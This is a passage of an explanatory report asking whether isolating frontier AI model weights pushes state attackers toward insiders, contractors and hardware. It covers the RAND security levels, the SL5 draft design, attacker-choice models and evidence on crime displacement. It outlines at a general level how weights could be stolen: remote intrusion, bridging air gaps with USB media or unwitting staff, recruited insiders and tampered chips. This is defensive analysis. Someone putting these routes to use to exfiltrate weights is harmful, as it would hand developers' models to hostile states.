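# Does isolating frontier AI model weights push state attackers toward insiders, contractors and hardware?

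## What isolating model weights means and which routes remain

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have strong reasons to guard them. Some developers and security researchers propose isolating the weights, which means keeping the systems that hold them on networks with no outside connections or only a few narrow ones.

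Isolating model weights mainly counters remote intrusion, which means breaking into a system over a network without help from anyone on site. It protects less against human-enabled access, which depends on a person near the target, who may not know they are helping, or on physical custody of the target's equipment. A state that can no longer get in over the network might therefore put more effort into employees, contractors and hardware. No public case directly tests whether states would do so.

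### Why a state would want the weights

The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect model weights, treats them as the product of everything spent on training. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding the work on data and algorithms. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage restrictions.

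Unreleased models may be more valuable to a state than public ones. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, predicts that China will want American developers' internal models, both future releases still in testing and specialised systems that speed up AI research. This prediction is based on motive, not on observed operations. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that once AI systems do much of the research, a company earns more from using a model internally than from serving it to customers.

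A developer can consider disconnecting a model from the internet if only its own staff and research systems use it, but not if millions of people query it online.

### How a remote theft works

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get closer to the weights, and notes that attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems. A theft usually combines several vectors.

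The attacker first needs to run code on some connected machine or log in to it. A deceptive email can make this possible, as can a password left in public code or a zero-day, which is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. The machine does not have to belong to the company. RAND recounts that the attackers who breached the password manager LastPass got in through a media program on an employee's personal computer, using a flaw that the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

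From there the attacker gains access to one machine after another until reaching one that can read the weights. A forgotten backup or a leftover training checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the model) is another possible target, and is often less well guarded. If the weights are encrypted, the attacker also needs the key or control of a machine that has already decrypted them. The attacker must then send the copy out over the network without being stopped.

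The size of the weights makes this last step difficult. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual learned numbers), according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, its weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Sending them over a line that carries one gigabit a second would take about twelve hours, and an attacker could hope to hide the transfer in a busy data centre's traffic. At one megabit a second, it would take about 17 months.

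### What an air gap and segmentation take away

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside world. Segmentation divides a network into parts with few, controlled connections between them. The two measures interrupt the steps of an attack at different points.

| Step in a remote theft | With an air gap | With segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold on an office machine | Still possible, but the machine has no link to the weights | Still possible |
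| Movement towards the weights | No network path; code has to arrive on a device or with a person | Only through the permitted connections |
| Steering the intrusion | No live commands; the code acts alone or waits for the next device | Possible if commands pass as permitted traffic |
| Reading the weights or stealing the key | No change for an attacker already inside | No change for an attacker already inside that part |
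| Sending out the copy | No network path; something physical has to leave, or a new link has to appear | Limited by the capacity and monitoring of the permitted connections |

Network segmentation is meant to prevent thefts like the one at the retailer Target, where attackers took financial data from 110 million customers. RAND notes that they entered the company's network through its heating and cooling system, which would have no route to anything valuable in a well-segmented network.

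An air gap goes further, but RAND describes several ways across one. An attacker can infect a connected computer and wait for somebody to carry a USB stick from it to the isolated side. Someone on site can plug in a device. The attacker can also disrupt a service the organisation badly needs, expecting that engineers in a hurry will connect a debugging machine to the isolated network.

Each of these methods relies on a person to bridge the gap, and in two of them that person may not know they are doing so. Malware that crosses on an engineer's USB stick therefore counts as human-enabled access, even if whoever wrote it is on another continent. If "a shift towards people" covers only recruited spies, fewer cases will count than if it also includes unwitting carriers like this engineer.

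Some routes fit neither description. Computers leak signals through radio emissions, sound and power use. RAND reports that many experts think these leaks are far too slow to carry a whole set of weights. They could still carry an encryption key. An attacker can also corrupt a software component at its source and let the developer bring it inside through the approved procedure.

### How strong an attacker the design has to stop

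RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The resources in the table follow this scale as restated in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Matching level |
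|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | Limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | The most cyber-capable states, standard operations | Between OC3 and OC5 | SL4 |
| OC5 | The same states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

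The top two classes, OC4 and OC5, differ as much in frequency as in budget. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful they give the highest priority. A state with a hundred targets can drop a difficult one, but it probably won't if that target is a developer's weights and they are at the top of its list. The 1,000 people in an OC5 operation include human-intelligence officers as well as hackers, so the state can approach employees without building a new team, and it may have been doing so alongside the hacking from the start.

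RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but says only that somebody could plausibly claim an SL5 system would thwart most OC5 operations. Isolation begins at SL4, with separated weight storage and hardware limits on output. At SL5, weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use. RAND offers the levels as rough benchmarks, and its interviewees disagreed sharply about the upper two.

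### The isolated design in the SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, government and data-centre firms. Their design has one boundary inside another.

The outer boundary surrounds what the authors call the SL5 Network, where the developer trains models, runs experiments and uses the results internally. This network has no connection to any outside network. It can span sites in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Each link runs through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. They leave open whether such long links can withstand a state attacker. If the links cannot, there is a remote route through the outer boundary.

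The Weight Enclaves sit inside the network and contain the systems that must read the weights directly to train, run or fine-tune the model or study its internals. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write programs interactively. Research experiments that a model devises and runs itself take place outside the enclave, in confined machines on the wider network.

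The authors call the enclaves air-gapped, but a managed connection carries code and queries in and answers out. By the definitions above, the outer boundary is an air gap and the inner one is tight segmentation.

Unlike an ordinary firewall, the inner boundary has a hardware cap on the rate of outbound data. The cap works because text is much smaller than weights. For illustration, a line of one megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 English words every second, which is ample for reading a model's answers, but Kimi K3's weights would take 17 months to leak through it. The cap holds even if nobody notices the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a number. They leave each developer to set the limit according to the size of its model and the threat it expects, and they concede that the approach fails if the useful output is not much smaller than the weights.

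Any transfer above the cap has to be made on encrypted physical media. The authors speculate that training across several sites, for example, might mean exchanging updates once a day by transporting drives between them.

Shipping weights physically instead of sending them over a cable may matter more than any other part of the design to whether attackers shift to other routes. Each bulk transfer becomes a parcel that someone packs, carries and receives. Because the weights are encrypted, stealing them in transit requires both the parcel and the key, or help from a person at one end.

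Training data and other outside files also have to enter the isolated environment. They first go to a physically separate staging area for automated screening, and staff review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues say sophisticated attackers can defeat the best screening now available.

Almost all of this is a proposal. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts current best practice at frontier developers below that level. In a safety framework assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one developer aims for protection against misuse "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2", three levels below SL5.

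Some parts are closer to ready than others. American intelligence agencies already have a construction standard for secure rooms, which the draft borrows, and the paired encryption devices follow an existing National Security Agency rule. The chips are a bigger obstacle. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell processors depend on the host computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. If attackers do change course in response to isolation this strict, most of that change has yet to happen.

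### Human-enabled routes into an isolated site

Twelve of RAND's 38 attack vectors fall under human intelligence or unauthorised physical access, and three more concern the supply chain. For an isolated site, the useful way to sort them is by who has access and how they got it.

An insider is anyone with authorised access. A state attacker may recruit a current employee through money, persuasion or threats, or it may choose and prepare a candidate before the developer hires them. Placing a candidate takes longer, but RAND points out that many organisations select on similar criteria, so a state can use people it trained years before it picked this target.

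Contractors are insiders employed by another firm, and an attacker who compromises that firm may reach the developer's data without going through the developer's own network. Maintenance workers often have no need to work with the weights, but they can enter the room. RAND notes that an attacker can use any service with access to a room containing a sensitive machine, including cleaning. Thiergart and colleagues would counter this with escorts, vetting and two-person integrity, a rule that nobody is alone with a protected asset.

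Any of these people can be a witting insider, who knows he is helping an attacker, or an unwitting one, who might accept a fee to try out a "demo product". Recruiters, who can pose as anyone, deliberately blur this distinction. For example, an employee who believes the company should be more open may knowingly leak to a supposed transparency campaign and never learn that a foreign intelligence service runs it.

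Once a system has no network connection, somebody has to carry data, updates and replacement parts across the air gap, and that person may unwittingly carry compromised media.

In a close-access operation, the attacker's own officers or devices get physically near the target, so the attacker doesn't need an authorised person. In London, thieves posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. RAND reports that a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a machine costs about $180. Its list of attacks extends to armed break-in and military seizure.

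Hardware custody means physical control of equipment during manufacture, shipping, repair, storage or disposal. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a chip in the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Old equipment is also a risk, and RAND cites several companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

Some of these routes help a thief get into an isolated room, while others help get data out. A doctored chip or an infected USB stick can bring code in, but several terabytes of weights must still leave through the only network exit, which has a cap on it. A discarded drive or an intercepted parcel is already outside. A witting insider may be able to help with both entry and removal. If isolation pushes states towards people, this suggests that they would favour those who can carry something out over those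 who can only let something in.

### The rival answers

Suppose that, some years after developers isolate their weights, most known thefts involved a person on site. Several quite different sequences of events could explain this.

One is displacement towards people. Displacement happens when a blocked attacker shifts effort to another route, target, time or goal. Here, the state would recruit or place more people, or intercept more hardware, than it otherwise would have. This would show up as a rise in human-enabled attempts.

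Isolation can raise the human-enabled share of successful attacks even if attackers don't change their behaviour (a composition effect). Suppose, for illustration, that before isolation a state makes 20 remote attempts, of which eight succeed, and five human-enabled attempts, of which two succeed. Human-enabled attempts then account for 20 per cent of its successes. If isolation cuts the remote successes to one and the state makes the same attempts as before, that share rises to two-thirds. A defender would still have good reason to spend more on personnel security, because most of the remaining losses would come from human-enabled attacks, but isolation would not have increased the threat from insiders.

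Telling these two apart requires counts of attempts, including failed ones, and almost no such counts are public. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public.

A state may also shift its effort away from the isolated weights. It could train its own model on the answers of a public one (distillation), target a less protected developer, or use a model whose developer releases the weights. Moonshot, for example, scheduled the full release of Kimi K3's weights for July 2026. A state could also go after the methods behind better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that these methods, unlike weights, generally do not exist as one digital object that a developer could isolate, and that a brief conversation can give some of them away. A state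 that switched from weights to methods might therefore recruit more insiders while no longer trying to steal weights, so the categories overlap a little.

Finally, the attacker may give up on theft. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it, and finds that once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads. A state could therefore wait and build an equivalent model itself instead of mounting an expensive, risky operation against an isolated site. Waiting is less attractive the more a delay of a year or two would harm the state, and that harm could be large if the model speeds up AI research.

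## When a blocked attacker changes route: a model

Whether a state turns to people once isolation blocks its hackers depends on how much each route is worth to it. The net value of a route is

pV − c − eL

where p is the chance that the operation succeeds, V is the value of the weights to the state, c is the cost of running the operation, e is the chance of exposure, and L is what the state loses if exposed. That loss might include arrested officers, sanctions, or a method the state had hoped to use elsewhere. If every route has a negative net value, the state does better by not attacking.

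Isolation lowers p for remote intrusion and may raise c, because intruders need rarer tools and more time. It does not make an insider more useful. The human-enabled route becomes more attractive only by comparison, so the size of any shift depends on the model's values for both routes.

### One operation, two routes

The figures in this example are illustrative, with costs and losses in millions of dollars. A remote intrusion has a 40% chance of success, costs 10 and has an expected exposure loss (eL) of 2. A human-enabled operation has a 20% chance of success, costs 5 and has an expected exposure loss of 6. Its exposure loss is higher on the assumption that a state can disown malware more easily than an arrested officer. The state can run only one operation.

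| Situation | Net value, remote | Net value, human-enabled | The state's best choice | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 100, no isolation | 40 − 12 = 28 | 20 − 11 = 9 | Remote | 40% |
| V = 100, isolation cuts remote p to 0.05 | 5 − 12 = −7 | 20 − 11 = 9 | Human-enabled | 20% |
| V = 100, isolation also cuts human p to 0.08 | 5 − 12 = −7 | 8 − 11 = −3 | No attack | 0% |
| V = 1,000, both cuts | 50 − 12 = 38 | 80 − 11 = 69 | Human-enabled | 8% |

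In the second row, isolation has pushed the state from hacking to recruiting, so every remaining attempt involves a person. The developer is still better off, because the chance of theft has halved.

Isolation also has to be fairly strict before it changes the attacker's route. With V at 100, hacking remains the better choice as long as its chance of success is above 21%. Cutting that chance from 40% to 25% would remove more than a third of the risk without giving the state a reason to recruit.

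The last two rows differ only in V, the value of the weights. With both cuts in place, a human-enabled operation is worth trying once V passes about 138, and hacking once V passes 240. Between those values, a human-enabled operation is the only route worth trying. Above 240, cost no longer deters the state from either route, although its chance of success is still far below the original 40%.

The lower value of 100 is close to the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. The higher value better fits RAND's top-priority operations, which can cost up to $1 billion, since a state is unlikely to spend that much on something it values at less. Making recruitment a few million dollars more expensive won't stop such a state, so the developer has to lower p.

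A much greater risk of exposure could also deter the state from using the human-enabled route. With V at 1,000 and both cuts in place, the expected exposure loss of that route would have to rise from 6 to more than 37 before the state preferred hacking. The formula assumes a risk-neutral attacker, for whom a 10% chance of losing $60 million is the same as a 1% chance of losing $600 million. Qian, Haskell and Tambe, in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, note that earlier models of this kind make the same assumption, although studies have found that some attackers, including terrorist groups, are risk-averse. A state that especially feared a diplomatic crisis would switch to the human-enabled route less readily than the table suggests.

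### Running both routes at once

A state may not have to choose. The leading states have the resources for many operations a year, so a valuable developer could face several at once. Suppose that V is 1,000, that the state runs both operations, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the other. Isolation cuts the remote chance to 5% and leaves the human one at 20%. The chance that at least one operation succeeds is one minus the chance that both fail:

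- Before isolation: 1 − (0.60 × 0.80) = 52%
- After isolation: 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24%

The human-enabled operation works 20% of the time both before and after isolation. It therefore works in 38% of the cases in which the state gets the weights before isolation (0.20 ÷ 0.52), and in 83% afterwards (0.20 ÷ 0.24). This increase is the composition effect, since the state has not recruited anyone extra.

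In this example, personnel security also reduces risk more after isolation than before it. Closing the human-enabled route completely would have cut the total risk by 12 percentage points before isolation (from 52% to 40%), compared with 19 points after (from 24% to 5%).

The state's incentives change by the same amount. Its human-enabled operation used to add 12 points to its overall chance of success and now adds 19, so extra effort on that route is worth more. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) models an attacker who chooses where to strike and how much effort to make. The attacker's payoff is the damage achieved times the target's value, minus the cost of effort and a fixed cost of mounting any attack. This resembles the formula above without the exposure term. The attacker adds effort until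 one more unit costs as much as the extra damage is worth to it.

If states behave like this, isolation would produce both a composition effect and some real displacement. The jump from 38% to 83% in the example comes from composition alone, so even a large rise in the human-enabled share is weak evidence that states have changed their behaviour.

### What the theory of defence allocation requires

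Much of the formal work on attackers who respond to defences concerns governments protecting many sites from terrorists. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) explains in plain terms a model later published by Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007). A defender spreads its resources over several targets without knowing how much the attacker values each one. The attacker sees this allocation and strikes the target with the highest expected payoff, which is the chance of success times the target's value to the attacker. Bier notes that the "targets" can also be different kinds of attack on a single asset, which is how the model applies to AI weights.

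In this model, strengthening one target makes an attack on the others more likely. When attacking has a cost, strengthening a target can also deter some attackers from attacking at all. The second and third rows of the table show these two effects.

Bier also finds that a target can be "too secure". If one target is nearly impregnable, the attacker may turn to another whose loss would harm the defender more, and the defender might do better to discard resources than to add them to the first target. This result depends on the targets having different values to the defender, which weakens it as an argument against isolation, because the developer loses the same weights whether the thief is a hacker or an engineer.

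Isolation could still raise the chance of theft if the human-enabled route was already more likely to succeed and the state had avoided it only because of its cost. Suppose V is 100 and hacking has a 15% chance of success at a total cost of 2, for a net value of 13. As before, the human-enabled route has a 20% chance of success and a net value of 9. If isolation cuts the chance of a successful hack to 10%, the net value of hacking falls to 8. The state switches to the human-enabled route, and the chance of theft rises from 15% to 20%.

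Isolation can raise the chance of theft by at most the human-enabled route's extra cost divided by V. The state originally preferred hacking, so the human-enabled route's advantage in success rate, multiplied by V, cannot have been worth more than that extra cost. In this case the limit is 9 ÷ 100, or nine percentage points. If the weights were worth 1,000, it would be less than one point. Isolation is therefore unlikely to backfire badly for the most valuable models, unless exposure of a human operation would cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars.

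The model rests on several assumptions, and not all of them fit a state attacking an AI developer:

- The attacker makes only one attack. This suits a group that a single operation would exhaust, but a leading state can attack by several routes, or several developers, in the same year.
- The attacker sees the defences perfectly. This is plausible for a large isolated facility and less so for the monitoring of staff.
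- Each extra dollar buys a little more protection, with diminishing returns. Someone who removes half the cables between a network and the internet has not built half an air gap.
- The defences don't affect how much the attacker wants the target. Bier acknowledges that an attacker who is unsure what is valuable might learn it from what the defender protects. A developer that isolates one model and not another may be telling a state which one to steal.

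In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) studies a related problem, including a case where the defender can also pay for border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations that protect every site at once. Some protections for model weights are roughly equivalent. The hardware cap on outbound data in the SL5 draft standard obstructs both a remote intruder and an insider who planned to send the weights out over the network. Counterintelligence work that identifies a state's interest in a developer may help against both its hackers and its recruiters. Measures like these leave a blocked attacker fewer alternatives, whereas a better firewall doesn't make the human-enabled route any harder.

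Powell's later paper, *Sequential, Nonzero-Sum "Blotto"* (2009), suggests how to divide the rest of the budget. It shows that a defender who moves first should allocate its resources to minimize the value of the attacker's best option, even when the two sides value the sites differently. In the example with V at 1,000, isolation alone leaves hacking with a net value of 38 and the human-enabled route with 189. More spending on network security would then achieve nothing against a state that can run only one operation, because that state would already choose the human-enabled route. The developer should spend on personnel and physical security until the human-enabled route's chance of success falls from 20% to about 5%, where the two routes are worth the same to the state.

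The theory also applies to competition between developers. Bier finds that defenders who each protect only their own target spend too much in total, because part of their spending diverts attacks to their neighbours. If any of three developers' models would suit a state equally well, isolation at one developer partly moves the risk to the other two. But a state that wants one particular model's weights can't switch developers so easily, so it puts more pressure on that developer's staff.

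### Many routes, of which one is enough

A state needs only one successful attempt to steal the weights, so the developer has to stop every attempt. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, find that multiple fronts put the defender at a considerable disadvantage. Even if the defender has the advantage on each front, its payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, and it sometimes does best to give up without fighting.

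RAND's list includes twelve attack vectors that rely on human intelligence or physical access. If each had a 2% chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 22%, slightly more than the 20% in the example. Closing one of the twelve completely would lower the total by less than two points. The vectors are not really independent, since an alert guard may stop several of them, but the calculation illustrates why fixing one human-enabled route at a time achieves little.

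*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) examines whether an attacker in this position should concentrate on one target or try them all. In its models, the best strategy depends on how decisive superior resources are. The attacker should attack every target if each side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the total spending there, since even a small effort then has some chance. If whoever spends more on a target is certain to win it, the attacker should attack at most one, chosen at random.

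In the first version, a defender with four targets should sometimes abandon all of them if the prize is worth more than one-third as much to the attacker as to the defender. With more targets, that fraction becomes smaller. An AI developer's weights could easily be worth enough to a state to meet this condition.

Kovenock and his co-authors tested these predictions on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University, who played as attackers and defenders of four targets. When the higher spender always won a target, the attackers behaved much as the theory predicted. When the lower spender also had a chance of winning, the theory predicted that attackers would go after all four targets, but they did so less than a quarter of the time. More than half the time they attacked one target or none. The researchers suggest that people may find it natural to concentrate their resources when a single success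 is enough.

If states share that habit, displacement would look like the second row of the table, with a clear move from one route to another. If they spread their effort, as an intelligence service with separate hacking and recruiting departments might, both routes would already be active before isolation, and much of the apparent shift would come from composition. We can't infer which pattern intelligence services follow from students playing for tokens in a laboratory. But attackers in the experiment spent more and won more often when the prize was worth more to them, which supports the importance of V.

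### Routes that help each other

The example treats the two routes as substitutes, so blocking one leaves the other as effective as before. But many operations need both a person and a network connection, which makes the routes complements.

Suppose the 20% chance of a human-enabled theft is the product of a 50% chance of recruiting someone with access and a 40% chance that this person then gets the weights out over the network. If isolation cuts the second chance to 16%, the overall chance falls to 8%, which is one way to arrive at the lower figure in the third row of the table. A developer can therefore make theft through an insider less likely to succeed without making recruitment harder.

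Within a chain like this, the attacker has to complete every step and the defender needs to stop only one, which reverses the weakest-link problem. Kovenock and Roberson combine the two situations in a model with several networks of interdependent targets, where the attacker has to defeat just one network and the defender has to protect them all. Routes to model weights probably have this mixed structure. Isolation breaks every chain that includes a transfer over a computer network, but it doesn't break a chain in which someone carries a drive out.

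An attacker can also use one route at an earlier stage to prepare for another. Hackers who break into a developer's ordinary office systems could steal personnel files and messages, which might show who can enter an enclave and who is short of money. Suppose this information raises a recruiter's chance of success from 12% to 20%. Isolating the weights wouldn't prevent this, because the office systems are still online. The state could keep hacking the same developer, but to support recruitment instead of to steal the weights directly. The number of intrusions wouldn't fall, so counting them wouldn't reveal the change in purpose.

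If V is 100 and the weights are isolated, securing the personnel files would cut the human-enabled route's net value from 9 to 1. Protection against recruitment may therefore depend partly on the security of office networks not connected to the weights.

### A limited supply of recruits and officers

So far the state has run at most one human-enabled operation at a time. Suppose instead that it could make any number of independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success and a total cost of 11, with V at 1,000. Before isolation it would hack and make 11 human-enabled attempts, since a twelfth would cost more than it added. After isolation it would stop hacking and make 13 human-enabled attempts.

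The increase is small because a state that values the weights so highly, and has unlimited recruits, would already be trying very hard. But the example is unrealistic, since the state would succeed about 95% of the time both before and after isolation. Real attempts aren't independent. A limited number of employees can reach the weights, and each failed approach may alert the others.

Trained officers are scarce too. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) treats the capacity for terrorism as a stock, like accumulated pollution. A state's capacity for human operations is also a stock, made up of officers, cover identities and agents already in place. When isolation begins, the state has only its existing stock, so using more of it against one developer means taking it away from another target.

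This lowers the net value of the human-enabled route. Suppose that V is 1,000, both cuts are in place, and the only available team of officers could earn the state 50 on another operation. The net value of using them against the developer falls from 69 to 19, and hacking, at 38, becomes the better choice again if the state has hackers to spare. A shortage of officers can therefore keep a state hacking even after isolation has nearly closed that route. The state can train more officers over several years, so the shift to people might come well after the isolation that caused it.

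Insiders can also be recruited only in whole numbers. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) models an attacker with two methods, one that can be scaled freely and one that comes in whole units with a fixed cost for recruiting and training. Its example is conventional and suicide terrorism, so it resembles espionage only in the structure of the costs. In the model, an attacker that has operatives ready doesn't rely on them exclusively, and it uses them more as recruiting and training become cheaper. If this also holds for states, some would still attempt remote intrusion even under strict isolation.

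Start-up costs can also delay a change of route. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that attackers put off making new exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) because the initial cost of developing one is large. Their evidence comes from two million attack signatures and mainly concerns criminals who attack many victims at once, not states. But a state with an established hacking unit and no agents near a developer faces a similar choice. Suppose V is 100, and the state has already paid 8 of the 10 that a remote intrusion costs but would have to spend an extra 10 to set up a human operation. After isolation cuts the chance of a successful remote intrusion to 5%, hacking has a net value of 1 and recruitment has a net value of −1, so the state keeps hacking.

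### Defenders who move second

The developer in the example isolates its weights once, but a real developer can watch what attackers do and respond. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender that faces 25 possible threats and knows only roughly what each would cost the attacker. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest unprotected route if it is profitable. The defender can then block that route, and the attacker looks for another.

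In the model, one defender must buy all its protection at the start, while another can add more later. When uncertainty about the attacker's costs is moderate, the first buys 12 defences and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. The second buys only nine in advance and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but its return on security spending is 53%, compared with 31% for the first. When uncertainty is much greater, the first defender buys no protection because it can't tell where protection is needed. The second buys seven defences and learns from each attack what to fix next.

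By this reasoning, a developer might isolate its weights, wait to see whether states turn to insiders, and only then pay for strict personnel security. But Böhme and Moore assume that the defender can afford the early losses; in their example, each attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. A state that steals a model's weights has a complete copy that the developer can't take back. With the figures used here, the first human-enabled operation after isolation has a 20% chance of succeeding before the developer has learned anything. Waiting is reasonable only if the developer can detect failed attempts.

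A developer could also err by basing its personnel security budget on how often people tried to recruit its staff in the past. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) compares the Gordon–Loeb model of security investment, which represents only the defender's decision, with a model in which attackers respond to defences. The Gordon–Loeb model underestimates how much a prudent defender needs to spend.

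The order of moves also depends on what each side can see. Arce and colleagues object to models in which the attacker always observes the defences first, because defenders can often hide their resources or move them quickly. Defenders can do this more easily with staff monitoring and random searches than with isolation, which takes years to design and build and involves many suppliers. A state that learns of the plans could start placing or recruiting people long before isolation takes effect. Some displacement might therefore come before isolation, and a comparison of insider cases before and after the change would miss it.

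Bier finds that a defender usually gains by making its defences public, because attackers then turn to less damaging targets or give up. For model weights, publicity helps if it persuades a state not to attack or diverts it to a route that is less likely to work, but it may also reveal a weakness. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) models a defender that knows which of its sites are vulnerable and an attacker that does not. Extra protection at a weak site reduces the damage from an attack but can also attract one. If weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, the defender does best to allocate its resources the same way however vulnerable the sites are. A developer that suddenly began strictly searching one maintenance contractor could show a state where to look, and might do better to impose the same searches on everyone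 who enters the building.

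## Measured displacement in crime, terrorism and payment fraud

Criminologists and economists have studied for decades whether attackers change route when a defence blocks them. They count crimes or attacks before and after a defence takes effect, both where it applies and where the attackers might have gone instead. None of these attackers is an intelligence service, but the results come from observed behaviour, whereas the models above rely on assumed payoffs.

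### Crime

Situational crime prevention makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding where it happens, for example with better locks or lighting. The standard objection is that offenders go elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009) tested this on 102 evaluations of such projects. Many evaluations allowed several checks for displacement, such as one for neighbouring streets and another for other types of crime, so the review covers 572 checks.

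Guerette and Bowers also looked for diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, in which crime falls even where the defence doesn't reach. This can happen because offenders don't know where the extra protection stops or decide that the remaining opportunities aren't worth the effort. The figures below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police.

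| Type of displacement | What the offender changes | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Victim or object | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All types | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, large or small, not the share of prevented crimes that happened somewhere else. Two reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. A rise in burglary next to a protected estate is consistent with displacement, but it could have other causes.

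To estimate how much crime moved, researchers need counts from the protected area, a surrounding buffer and a comparison area elsewhere. Suppose that after a prevention project starts, burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area and rise from 50 to 60 in the buffer. If burglaries in the comparison area stay level, the project prevented 40 burglaries and displaced 10, for a net gain of 30. But if they fell by a tenth there, the protected area would have had 90 without the project and the buffer 45. The project then prevented 30 and displaced 15, for a net gain of 15.

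Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data for this kind of calculation. Where crime did move to nearby places, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area. In an earlier review of 33 studies by Eck (1993), only three reported substantial displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes an evaluation of a British neighbourhood-renewal programme that found spatial displacement in 2% of 383 buffer zones and diffusion in 23%.

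*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, 2010) was designed mainly to measure displacement. Police in Jersey City, New Jersey, cracked down on one area with concentrated drug and violent crime and another with concentrated prostitution, while researchers monitored the surrounding streets to see whether crime moved there. They found evidence of diffusion, meaning that the benefits of the crackdowns spread to the streets around both sites. Offenders told interviewers that they had stayed put partly because other offenders controlled the alternative areas. The study covers only two sites and was built to detect immediate, short-distance movement, so it can't rule out that crime moved across the city or moved a year later.

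Most of this research concerns movement from one place to another. A state that gives up hacking a developer and recruits one of the developer's engineers instead would be changing its method but not its target, which is tactical displacement. Only 49 of the 572 checks were for tactical displacement, and few of the underlying evaluations were designed to detect it reliably.

One of the better-designed exceptions is a study by Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004) of a scheme that gated the alleys behind houses. Burglars kept targeting the same houses, but those who could no longer reach the back began entering more often through the front or by other ways in. This tactical displacement wasn't immediate, and an evaluation that stopped after a few months might have missed it. Even so, crime in the area fell substantially.

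The reviews may miss some displacement, because offenders may move to a jurisdiction that shares no data or switch to offences that victims seldom report. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges that its figures may be undercounts for this reason, although it also presents the research as a way for police to answer critics of their projects. Underreporting is extreme in espionage, since a successful recruitment may leave nothing for anyone to report.

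### Terrorism

Terrorist groups resemble state attackers more than burglars do, because they plan, have a budget and often persist for years. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988 to examine six policies, including installing metal detectors at airports and fortifying embassies.

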